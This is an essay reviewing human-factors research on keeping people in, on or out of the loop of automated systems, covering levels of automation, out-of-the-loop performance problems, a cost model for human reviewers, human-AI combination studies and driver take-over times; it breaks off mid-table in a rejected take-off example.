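# Keeping a person in the loop or handing control to automation: how dynamism, experience, safety-criticality and transparency bear on the choice

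## What it means to be in or out of the loop, and who decides

Automation, the use of machines for work that people would otherwise do, rarely removes people altogether. Someone still approves what the machine proposes, watches it run, or waits to take over when it fails. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have argued since the 1970s about which of these roles suits which task. They describe a person's role by its position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it, senses the result and acts again. The term probably comes from control theory, according to Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*.

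A driver who sees the car ahead slow down and presses the brake pedal is in the loop, because nothing happens until a person acts. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car when the traffic ahead slows. A driver who watches it and can brake at any moment is on the loop. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply pressure many times a second to stop the wheels from locking, and the driver neither takes part in this nor supervises it. The driver has to be out of the loop for that part of braking, since anti-lock brakes are among the devices that *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists, with airbags and pacemakers, as leaving no time for a person to intervene.

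Generally, a person is in the loop if the system's decision takes effect only after that person acts or approves. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while that person supervises and can step in. If nobody takes part or supervises at the time, the human is out of the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses much the same definitions for current AI systems.

A driver can be in the loop for some decisions but not for others. Merat and colleagues describe driving as nested loops that run at different speeds: steering and braking take milliseconds to seconds, lane changes and junctions take seconds to minutes, and choosing a route takes minutes to hours. A driver using adaptive cruise control is on the loop for braking but in the loop for the route. Similarly, according to the National Academies' *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems*, NASA's Mars rovers get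 round obstacles on their own while controllers on Earth choose destinations and deal with equipment failures. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a human is in the loop for a particular decision, but little sense to ask it of a whole car or spacecraft.

Writers also use "out of the loop" for both a role and a state of mind. Some of the driving researchers whom Merat and colleagues review apply it to anyone whose hands and feet are off the controls, others only to drivers who have stopped paying attention. A person's role and state of mind can differ. *In, on, and out of the loop* (Barshi, 2024) mentions Tesla drivers who slept while the car kept its lane and its distance. They were supposed to be on the loop, as supervisors, but were out of it because they were asleep. Barshi, who studies pilots and controllers at NASA, thinks the supervisor's position is the hard one, and illustrates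 this with a coffee maker. Working the machine by hand is easy, and so is setting a timer and going to bed. But someone who had to supervise it all night would need to stay awake and know every state it passes through, when each change is due and how each could go wrong.

### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a finer description than the three positions. It splits a task into four stages at which a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In braking, a radar measures the gap to the car ahead, a computer works out how soon the two cars will collide, either the driver or the system decides to brake, and either one applies the brakes. A collision warning automates the first two stages and leaves the rest to the driver, while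 emergency braking automates all four.

Within a stage, the machine can have more or less authority. MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises five levels that the human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris identified in 1995. At that time, "AI" in such work usually meant a program applying rules taken from specialists. Sharkey's *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) sets out five closely matching levels for attacks on targets.

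| What the machine may do | Endsley and Kiris's name | Sharkey's version for weapons | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No automation | A person deliberates about the target before any attack | In the loop |
| Suggest | Decision support | The program lists targets and a person chooses | In the loop |
| Act once a person agrees | Consensual AI | The program selects a target and a person must approve | In the loop |
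| Act unless a person objects | Monitored AI | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | On the loop |
| Act alone | Full automation | The program selects and attacks with nobody involved | Out of the loop |

Replacing approval with a veto reverses what happens when the operator does nothing. An attack that would not have happened without the operator's approval now goes ahead if the operator is too distracted to veto it.

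Authority can also differ from stage to stage. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes ten arrangements, each of which assigns four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) to the person, the computer or both. In "batch processing", the person generates the options and picks one, and the computer carries it out. In a "rigid system", the computer generates the options and the person can only choose among them. Researchers often combine stage and level into a single measure, the degree of automation, which rises as the machine takes over later stages and as it gains authority within each stage.

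Shneiderman objects to the scale because a single line from human control to full automation implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He gives the example of a surgical robot, which is highly automated but lets the surgeon make finer incisions than an unaided hand could. Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the best-known version, a list of ten levels from 1978, remarked in 2000 that people had taken it more seriously than expected. In an exchange with Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. These criticisms apply mostly to using the levels to predict performance, and the levels are still hard to do without for describing who does what.

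### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

People who supervise an automated system tend to notice its faults later, and control it less well by hand, than people who have been doing the task all along. This is called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Merat and colleagues trace the finding to experiments in the late 1970s and early 1980s, in which pilots removed from manual control by automation were slower to detect changes in how the aircraft responded and recovered from them less well. The usual explanation has three parts.

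One effect of being out of the loop is that people check the machine less. Their attention fades when there is little to see, and after a machine has worked for months, they trust it enough that checking feels pointless. Complacency means checking less than the machine's failure rate warrants. Kaber and Endsley describe the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit. The crew relied on a system that should have warned them that the flaps and slats were wrongly set for take-off. The warning failed, the crew did not check by hand, and only one person on board survived.

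Another is the loss of situation awareness, which is a person's perception of the current state, understanding of what it means and expectation of what comes next. In another of Kaber and Endsley's cases, an engine on a Boeing 747 gradually failed over the Pacific while the autopilot compensated. The pilot did not know anything was wrong until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. The autopilot's effectiveness made this worse, because holding the aircraft steady hid the symptom that a pilot flying by hand would have felt.

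In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied the cause of this problem using a navigation task in which an expert system helped people make decisions. When the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris judged the most likely cause of the low awareness to be the shift from active to passive processing, because people understand a situation less fully when they watch a choice being made than when they make it themselves.

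The last part is unpractised skill. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, notes that an experienced operator moves an industrial process smoothly to a new output level with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may run the plant like a novice when the automation fails.

When Merat and colleagues wrote, it was less clear how far all this applied to ordinary cars as well as to cockpits and control rooms. They noted that automation was commonly said to impair drivers' responses, but still "without concrete evidence".

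### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a British psychologist, turned these observations into an argument about design that people still cite; *The ironies of human factors* (2025) opens by restating it. In this argument, a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates everything possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, usually the abnormal conditions. These are the hardest part of the job because something has already gone wrong, the standard responses may not work, and the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Yet automation has taken over the routine work that would have maintained that skill.

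Operators also need time to learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge doubts that operators can reliably keep watch over an automated system. She cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators write a log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer is there because it takes more into account than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and has no obvious ground for overruling one. She concludes that the most successful systems, which almost never need a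 person, may need the most spending on operator training.

This short paper bases its argument on other people's studies, mainly in process industries, and does not measure how often the trouble occurs. Its criticism is of arrangements that leave a person responsible for abnormal conditions. It applies strongly to any system whose safety case relies on the operator to intervene, but hardly to a lift, where nobody expects the passenger to take over.

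### Who decides

Three different parties can settle whether a person takes part, and much confusion comes from not saying which one is meant.

A designer or regulator can decide a person's role in advance. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of design standards from the US aviation regulator, covers how to allocate functions and choose levels of automation. Designers can also keep people out of the loop by not telling them about the automation. Shneiderman gives the example of MCAS, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed that it could not fail. Pilots did not know it existed, because the manual did not describe it, and they had not been trained to override it.

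The user decides by switching the automation on or off, as when a driver engages cruise control or a householder overrides a thermostat. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) would extend this option to AI systems generally through "variable autonomy", which lets a user take or give up control of parts of a system while it runs. They warn that a person who is put in a position to decide still lacks control without the information or the available actions to change the outcome.

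Finally, the system itself can hand control back. Robohub's *Split second decisions* describes European research on how a car might judge whether its driver is ready, for instance by tracking the driver's eyes. Riender Happee of Delft University of Technology, who coordinated the project, reported that people in a limited number of tests did not always perform as required. He was close to concluding that the car must always be able to resolve the situation itself if the driver fails to respond. If he is right, designers cannot rely on a handover request for safety and must also build in what the car will do when the driver does not respond.

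The designer's choices limit what the user and the system can decide. A user can operate only the switches the designer included, and a system hands back control only under conditions that somebody wrote or trained into it. Methnani and colleagues use "human in command" for this outer layer of control, in which people set the conditions for a system's use even if nobody watches it run.

### What people choose and what works better

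Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. This shows that the operators preferred manual control, but not whether the plant ran better or worse under it. She also expected people to remain in high-risk systems partly because the public would not accept such systems without them. That reason is also a preference, and it would hold even if the person contributed nothing to safety.

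*History and future of human-automation interaction*, a 2019 review by Janssen, Donker and colleagues, recalls an older distinction between misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is relying on it too little. Both terms assume a standard for the right amount of reliance, which cannot be determined just by watching what users do. It requires comparing results with and without the person. That comparison needs to account for failures, because an arrangement that does well on ordinary days may do badly when the automation fails. Kaber and Endsley report that the out-of-the-loop problem does more harm during failures than in normal operation.

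For each of four factors that bear on the decision, we can ask both what people choose and what produces better results. Dynamism is how quickly and unpredictably the situation changes while someone is deciding. Automation experience is a user's history with a particular system or with automation in general. It is distinct from expertise in the task, since a veteran pilot can be new to an autopilot. Safety-criticality is how severe and irreversible the harm from a wrong decision would be. Transparency is how much a system shows its user about what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen.

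The review by Janssen and colleagues gives some reason to single out these factors. They searched fifty years of one journal, the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, found 218 articles on automation among 3,249, and sorted them by theme. The early articles dealt largely with contained uses such as computerised psychological tests. Later ones moved into settings that demand a quick response, or where a wrong action can be disastrous, and towards users who are not professionals. Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting was subjective, and what researchers studied is only a rough guide to what people were using. The trends are still clear enough, and the automated car combines them all. Its user has seldom had the training of a pilot or plant operator, may have seconds to respond, and knows little about how the system works beyond what it shows.

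## What a person in the loop adds, and what it costs

A person who approves an automated system's decisions affects the outcome only by changing some of them. The person prevents a loss by correcting a wrong decision and causes one by overriding a correct decision. Reviewing also takes time, whether or not the person changes anything. Comparing the results with and without the person requires six quantities. The values in this table are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

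| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of the automation's decisions that are wrong | 0.02 |
| C | Cost of a wrong decision that nobody corrects | 1,000 |
| d | Detection rate: share of the wrong decisions that the person notices and corrects in time | 0.6 |
| f | Share of the correct decisions that the person wrongly overrides | 0.01 |
| K | Cost of a wrong override | 100 |
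| h | Cost of review and delay, for each decision | 3 |

Without the person, the average loss per decision is pC, the error rate times the cost of an error. With the person, some errors still get through, which costs p(1 − d)C on average. The person also overrides some correct decisions, which costs (1 − p)fK, and review and delay cost h every time. The average loss with the person is therefore

p(1 − d)C + (1 − p)fK + h

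and the person is worth including when

pdC > h + (1 − p)fK

The left side is the loss that the person prevents, and the right side is the loss that the person adds.

With the values in the table, the automation alone loses 20 per decision. Including the person reduces the loss by 8.02 to 11.98, made up of 8 from uncaught errors, 0.98 from wrong overrides and 3 from review. If the person catches only 15% of the errors and everything else stays the same, the loss from uncaught errors rises to 17 and the total to 20.98, which is 0.98 worse than the automation alone. The break-even detection rate is about 20%.

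These two reviewers would be hard to tell apart by watching them work. Nearly all the decisions are correct, so the good reviewer approves about 98% of them and the bad one about 99%. To find out which kind it has, an organisation needs to deliberately test what happens to the errors.

Suppose the developers make the automation ten times more reliable, so that p falls to 0.002. The automation alone now loses 2 per decision, while review costs 3, so even a reviewer who caught every error would cost more than they saved. As automation improves, the detection rate needed to justify a reviewer rises, but the actual rate may well fall because people check a machine less when it has rarely been wrong. Review can still be worthwhile if errors are expensive enough. With p at 0.002 and C at 100,000, the break-even detection rate is about 0.02.

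Each of the four factors changes more than one term. Dynamism lowers d, because the person has less time to notice and correct an error, and raises h if delay is harmful. Experience with automation can raise or lower d and f, and practice with a system can make review quicker. Safety-criticality raises C, but it can also raise K, because a pilot who overrides a correct collision warning may cause the collision. Transparency is supposed to raise d and lower f, but reading what the system shows takes time, which raises h.

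The same comparison works for a person on the loop, but delay costs less and d is probably lower.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each decision separately, so it doesn't account for people gradually losing skills they don't practise. A detection rate of 0.6 in the first month may fall later. The lost skill also matters when the automation is unavailable and somebody has to do the whole job.

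It also leaves out accountability. A hospital or an army may want a particular person to answer for each decision, even if that person hardly ever catches an error. This could be a good reason to include someone, but it's separate from preventing losses and doesn't raise d.

People may be bad at spotting the mistakes they would have made themselves, so their errors can be correlated with the automation's. The detection rate doesn't show this, because it is an average over all the automation's mistakes. Suppose half of a system's errors are obvious glitches, of which the reviewer catches 90%, and half come from ambiguous cases, of which the reviewer catches 10%. The overall detection rate is 0.5, but a test that used only glitches would put it at 0.9. If the ambiguous cases also did the most harm, even 0.5 would overstate the reviewer's value.

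Price complained in 1985 that methods for dividing work between people and machines assumed a supply of data on human performance that designers could adjust to the conditions of each new system. Price wrote that such data did not exist "and they probably never will". Jamieson and Skraaning, who recall the complaint in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, think the prediction has held up. If so, designers can't look up d for a new system in a handbook. The formula is still useful for finding the break-even point and seeing which estimate matters most, but it can't replace measuring.

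### Degree of automation and the response to failure

Few of the older experiments report anything like d, but many measured how well people performed while the automation worked and after it stopped. Researchers expected a pattern called the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) with a system that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. Compared with a less automated version, a more automated one should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but leave them worse off if it fails.

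The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by three of them and another colleague. It covers 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual control at rank 0. They also ranked the conditions by how well people did, counting two as tied unless they differed by a statistically significant amount.

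To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's tau, a correlation for ranked data. It is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. These are the averages across experiments:

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +.509 |
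| Manual performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance, worse manual performance after a breakdown, and lower situation awareness. The evidence is strongest for the routine benefit. Only five of the nine experiments on breakdowns showed the expected harm. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain, and the average effect was barely statistically significant.

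The correlations measure order, not size. A tau of −.337 could come from breakdowns that delayed people by two seconds or from ones that lost them the aircraft, so we can't turn it into a value for d or C. It also concerns how people perform when they have to do the task by hand after a complete breakdown, which is slightly different from detection. A reviewer facing a wrong but plausible recommendation must first notice that anything is wrong, which may be the harder part.

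The meta-analysis did not support Endsley and Kiris's 1995 suggestion that an intermediate level of automation might give most of the benefit with little of the harm, because each step up seemed to add some risk after a breakdown. It did suggest that the step from gathering and analysing information to recommending or choosing an action matters more than the others. In the six experiments whose conditions differed across that step, the correlation was +.68 with routine performance and −.90 with performance after a breakdown.

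The proposed explanation is close to Endsley and Kiris's point about active and passive processing. It leads to the advice that designers leave the person some part in choosing and carrying out actions if manual takeover is a serious concern. But the −.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. I would not treat it as establishing the boundary, although it's sensible for designers to be careful there.

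### The dispute over expert operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, object that most of these 18 experiments tested students on laboratory tasks. Only four tested anyone else, and only one of those, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown. It found that the degree of automation made no difference. More automation improved routine performance in a study of airline pilots but worsened it in a study of military personnel routing drones. These results show no consistent pattern, but four studies are too few to establish one.

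They also doubt that anyone can rank real systems in this way. Several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off independently, so it is often impossible to say which of two combinations is more automated. This problem did not arise in the 2014 meta-analysis because every experiment in it compared conditions with a clear order.

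Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's whole control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures using a computerised procedure system, and the experiment compared manual procedures with three degrees of automation. During a test of the system that relieves pressure in the plant, one valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue to its next step. The crews were supposed to notice this and close a second valve to block the leak. They faced the same fault again later in the scenario, when other equipment failed and the reactor shut down.

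Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, but workload and the crews' handling of the failure did not change detectably. These results did not fit the lumberjack effect.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, and two of their objections seem to me the most important.

First, the valve failed while the support system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns how people perform when they lose the automation they rely on or get wrong advice from it. A more capable assistant that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. Second, the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether there was a trade-off between routine performance and performance in failures.

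Wickens and colleagues also questioned how the study measured awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, as Wickens and colleagues point out. With eight crews, the study might also have missed a real difference in performance. The operators themselves did report more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased, as expected.

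In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), the two researchers answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios to give the test more statistical power, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. They thought it unfair to hold their awareness measure to a strict standard when the 2014 meta-analysis had accepted indirect measures, such as errors that suggested a lack of awareness. They also argued that unfamiliarity with the new system or a dislike of automation could explain the operators' ratings.

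Endsley renewed the criticism in 2024, objecting, among other things, that operators who rate the importance of readings afterwards have the benefit of hindsight. The reply was that the stuck valve had been a recurring problem throughout the scenario, so the operators had been keeping track of it rather than reconstructing an isolated event from memory.

Each design supports only part of what its defenders want it to show. In the laboratory experiments, the experimenters set the degree of automation and then took the automation away, so the results are good evidence that the harm can occur. But the participants were students with a few hours' training, so the results cannot show how large the harm is for a crew with years of practice. The simulator study had the right people doing the right kind of work, and it is evidence against any claim that more automation always leaves operators less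 aware. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would catch the automation's own mistakes, because its procedure system failed in a fairly obvious way, by stopping when it could not continue, and did not give the crews plausible but wrong instructions.

Wickens and colleagues call the effect's application to complex real work an open question, so the designer of a control room has no basis for assuming either that experts will catch the errors or that they won't.

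### When a supporting display fails

One natural response to the lumberjack effect is to give people both kinds of automation, so that the machine chooses and carries out the action while a simpler display helps the person check it. A 2025 experiment in simulated air traffic control tested this with 192 participants, who had to detect aircraft on course to come too close to each other.

The simpler automation highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left the participant to resolve the conflicts. The more advanced automation resolved them itself. Some participants had one kind and some had both, and the automation failed once for each participant. The baseline is the group that had only the advanced automation.

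| Automation provided | What failed | Share of participants who missed the failure, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced only | Advanced | Baseline |
| Both | Advanced only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

When the highlighting kept working, participants noticed the failure of the advanced automation 23.6 seconds sooner than the baseline group did, and fewer of them missed it. When the highlighting failed too, participants did worse than if they had never had it. They had apparently come to rely on it to show them where to look, so they paid little attention to aircraft pairs that weren't highlighted.

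This is a practical case of the correlated-error problem. A checking display raises d only if it still works when the main automation goes wrong. If both take their data from the same radar or the same model, one fault may disable both, and the display can then make an error harder to notice. A designer adding such a display needs to know how often the two would fail together.

Participants with highlighting alone were the most likely to miss a failure, even though their automation never chose an action. This counts against the idea of a boundary at action selection. Perhaps automating the choice of what to look at can be as risky as automating the choice of what to do. However, the experiment tested only one failure, so it shows how people respond to the first unexpected failure but not how they would adapt after several.

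### People combined with AI, compared with either alone

The experiments described so far vary how much the machine does. Other studies come closer to the formula because they measure how well the person, the AI system and the two together perform the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

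They compared the combination with the person alone, to see whether the AI helps the person, and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. They report both comparisons as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

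The average combines two very different results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The second result is most relevant to whether to keep a reviewer, because the alternative in that case is to let the AI decide alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks. On two of them the AI was right 73% of the time:

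| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

These figures give lower bounds on d and f. The AI made 27 errors in every 100 decisions. On the bird pictures, accuracy rose by 17 points, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, which means d was at least 0.63. On the hotel reviews, accuracy fell by 4 points, so for every 100 decisions people spoiled 4 more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, the reviewer's own accuracy is a useful clue to d, but not a substitute for measuring it.

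Results also differed significantly between two types of task. When people chose among fixed options, the person and the system together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 results and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These experiments predate most of today's AI systems, and few of them used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, on an almost entirely new set of studies. Again, combinations of people and AI did better overall than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Excluding outlying experiments shrank the second figure to −0.20.

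The update warrants some caution because it's a preprint and AI agents found the studies, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, and an agent built on another company's model checked further samples. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but two AI models can miss the same errors. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to lag behind the newest models.

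Another weakness is that only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update tested the AI alone. The rest can show how much AI improves a person's work, but not whether the person improves on what the AI would do alone. An organisation deciding whether to keep its staff in the loop has the same gap in its evidence if it has measured only how much they improved after getting an AI assistant.

A reviewer who lowers average accuracy can still be worth having if the errors they correct do much more harm than the ones they introduce. Suppose the people judging hotel reviews had corrected 5 of the AI's errors in every 100 decisions and wrongly overridden 9 of its correct answers. Accuracy would fall by the 4 points actually observed. But if each uncorrected error did 10 units of harm and each wrong override did 1, the reviewers would have prevented 50 units of harm and caused 9, before counting their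 time.

In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave its answer and a person made the final decision, as the formula assumes. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the true value could easily have been negative. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues again found better results where people and AI divided the work, and this time the difference was statistically significant. They call the finding exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that an organisation with a poor reviewer could give that person the part of the task that people do better, instead of removing them.

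## Dynamism: whether a person has time to decide and understands what has changed

A situation can be dynamic because it moves fast, because it changes in ways nobody planned for, or because it requires many decisions an hour. Speed and a high volume of decisions are reasons to automate, since a person needs time for every decision and a computer needs very little. Unpredictable change can be a reason to keep a person in control, since designers build automation for the situations they expect.

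A task often has one of these properties without the others. A spam filter handles an enormous number of messages, but hardly any are urgent. A company in the first weeks of a pandemic faces an unfamiliar situation but has days to think about it. A pilot whose engine fails on the runway has a second or two to respond to a rare event, so the lack of time favors automation, while the unfamiliarity may favor the pilot. A single rating of how dynamic a task is would hide that conflict.

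### The time test

A person can prevent harm only by noticing that something is wrong, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it before the harm happens:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < T

T is the time from the first sign of trouble to the harm. If the left side is always larger than T, the detection rate d is zero and a reviewer adds cost without preventing any harm.

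If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with an obstacle 100 metres ahead, T is 100/30, or 3.3 seconds. But acting includes the time the car takes to slow down. If hard braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 30²/(2 × 8) = 56 metres to stop. The driver therefore has to start braking within the first 44 metres, which the car covers in about 1.5 seconds. Swerving may need less room, but then the driver has to check that the next lane is clear.

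### How long drivers take

Most measurements come from simulated cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and the driver has to take over. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured take-over time from the request, or from the event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

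Much of that spread reflects how much time the experimenters allowed. In one experiment, drivers braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds. In another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. Across the studies, the average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, where a collision was at most eight seconds away or the experimenters told participants to react as fast as possible. It was 3.95 seconds when no collision was foreseeable or participants had at least 15 seconds to spare.

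Comparisons within a single experiment are better evidence of what causes the differences, because other conditions stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found these average changes:

| Comparison | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long rather than short time to respond | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device rather than not | +1.33 seconds |
| Doing a hands-free visual task rather than no task | +0.29 seconds |
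| Receiving a take-over request rather than none | −0.58 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time rather than the first | −1.00 second |

A smaller set of studies suggests that a sound or vibration saves about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual request. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so 2.72 seconds is not a fixed human limit. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. A fast response to an urgent request may also be a poor one. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that drivers given short deadlines tend to take over quickly but over-react.

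A driver who starts braking after the average of 2.25 seconds does so within the 3.3 seconds in which the car would reach the obstacle, but has only 32.5 metres left and hits it at about 70 km/h. At the overall average of 2.72 seconds, the impact speed is about 89 km/h. To stop in time, the driver who needs 2.25 seconds has to get the warning about 124 metres away.

Even that distance suits only the average driver. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the pooled figures are averages, that individuals may take much longer, and that collisions come from these outliers. If take-over times averaged 2.25 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second, and followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, only about 21% of drivers would brake soon enough to stop within 100 metres. For 99% of them to stop in time, the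 car would have to allow 5.5 seconds for the take-over, which means recognising the obstacle about 220 metres away. The standard deviation is an assumption, but under any distribution with slow outliers some drivers need much longer than the average, and Liang and colleagues report that take-over times typically have such outliers.

Drivers have taken over faster in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 take-overs from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. The drivers and events differed from those in the simulators, so this doesn't show that simulator studies overstate take-over times. Liang and colleagues conclude that no single take-over time applies to every situation. They propose that designers look at the "takeover buffer", which is the time available minus the time the driver needs.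 A negative buffer is dangerous, but if the buffer is very large, drivers may treat the request as a false alarm because it comes too early.

### Taking over and understanding the situation

Liang and colleagues note that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet onto the controls varies little between situations, probably because this is close to a reflex. They therefore count a take-over only from the first deliberate input, usually when the driver has turned the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel.

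A driver who makes a deliberate input may still not be driving normally. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues tested 20 people in a simulator that reproduces a car's motion. The participants answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself, and the car alerted them to take over 5, 10 or 30 seconds before an event. Their driving took 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal after the physical take-over.

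This figure is rough because it comes from 20 participants, but it is several times longer than the take-over itself. A driver may have enough time to brake but not enough to do anything that requires knowing where the other cars are. Schwarz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared take-over requests given five and seven seconds before an obstacle. People took over in both cases, but those with five seconds braked more and had less time to check their blind spots.

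Automation can also leave a driver mistaken about what has changed. In *Adaptive Automation*, a chapter on moving control between people and machines, Inagaki (2003) describes adaptive cruise control following one car when another cuts in between them. The driver may wait for the system to brake, assuming it has detected the new car. If the system is still following the original car, it won't brake, and waiting uses up the time available to act. Inagaki therefore recommends that the display show which car the system is following. This helps only if the driver can read the display at a glance.

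### The decision to abandon a take-off

Inagaki's best-known example applies the time test to who should have the final say. An engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway. The pilot can either abandon the take-off or take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. The choice depends on V1, a speed calculated for each take-off from the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1 and continue otherwise.

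The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it warrants stopping and start to close the throttles. Inagaki built a probabilistic model on these assumptions:

- The sensor may give a false alert.
- The pilot may misunderstand the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure, and may be unable to say whether the alert is right.
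- A wrong or late decision has a cost, which depends on the situation.

Once an alert has sounded, the model compares the expected loss if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer decides. Inagaki concluded that neither should always have authority. The pilot should have it when the aircraft is well below V1, and the computer when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these two cases, the choice depends on the circumstances.

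A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why the answer changes with speed. Suppose 80% of alerts are real, and below V1 the computer stops the aircraft at every alert. The pilot correctly ignores 70% of the false alerts, but hesitates over 10% of the real ones and stops late. Compared with the computer, the pilot avoids a needless stop in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of alerts but stops late in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of them.

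| Speed | Cost of a needless stop | Extra cost of a late stop | Loss the pilot prevents, per alert | Loss the pilot adds, per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well below V1 | 10 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Almost at V1 | 50 | 1,000 | 7 | 80 |

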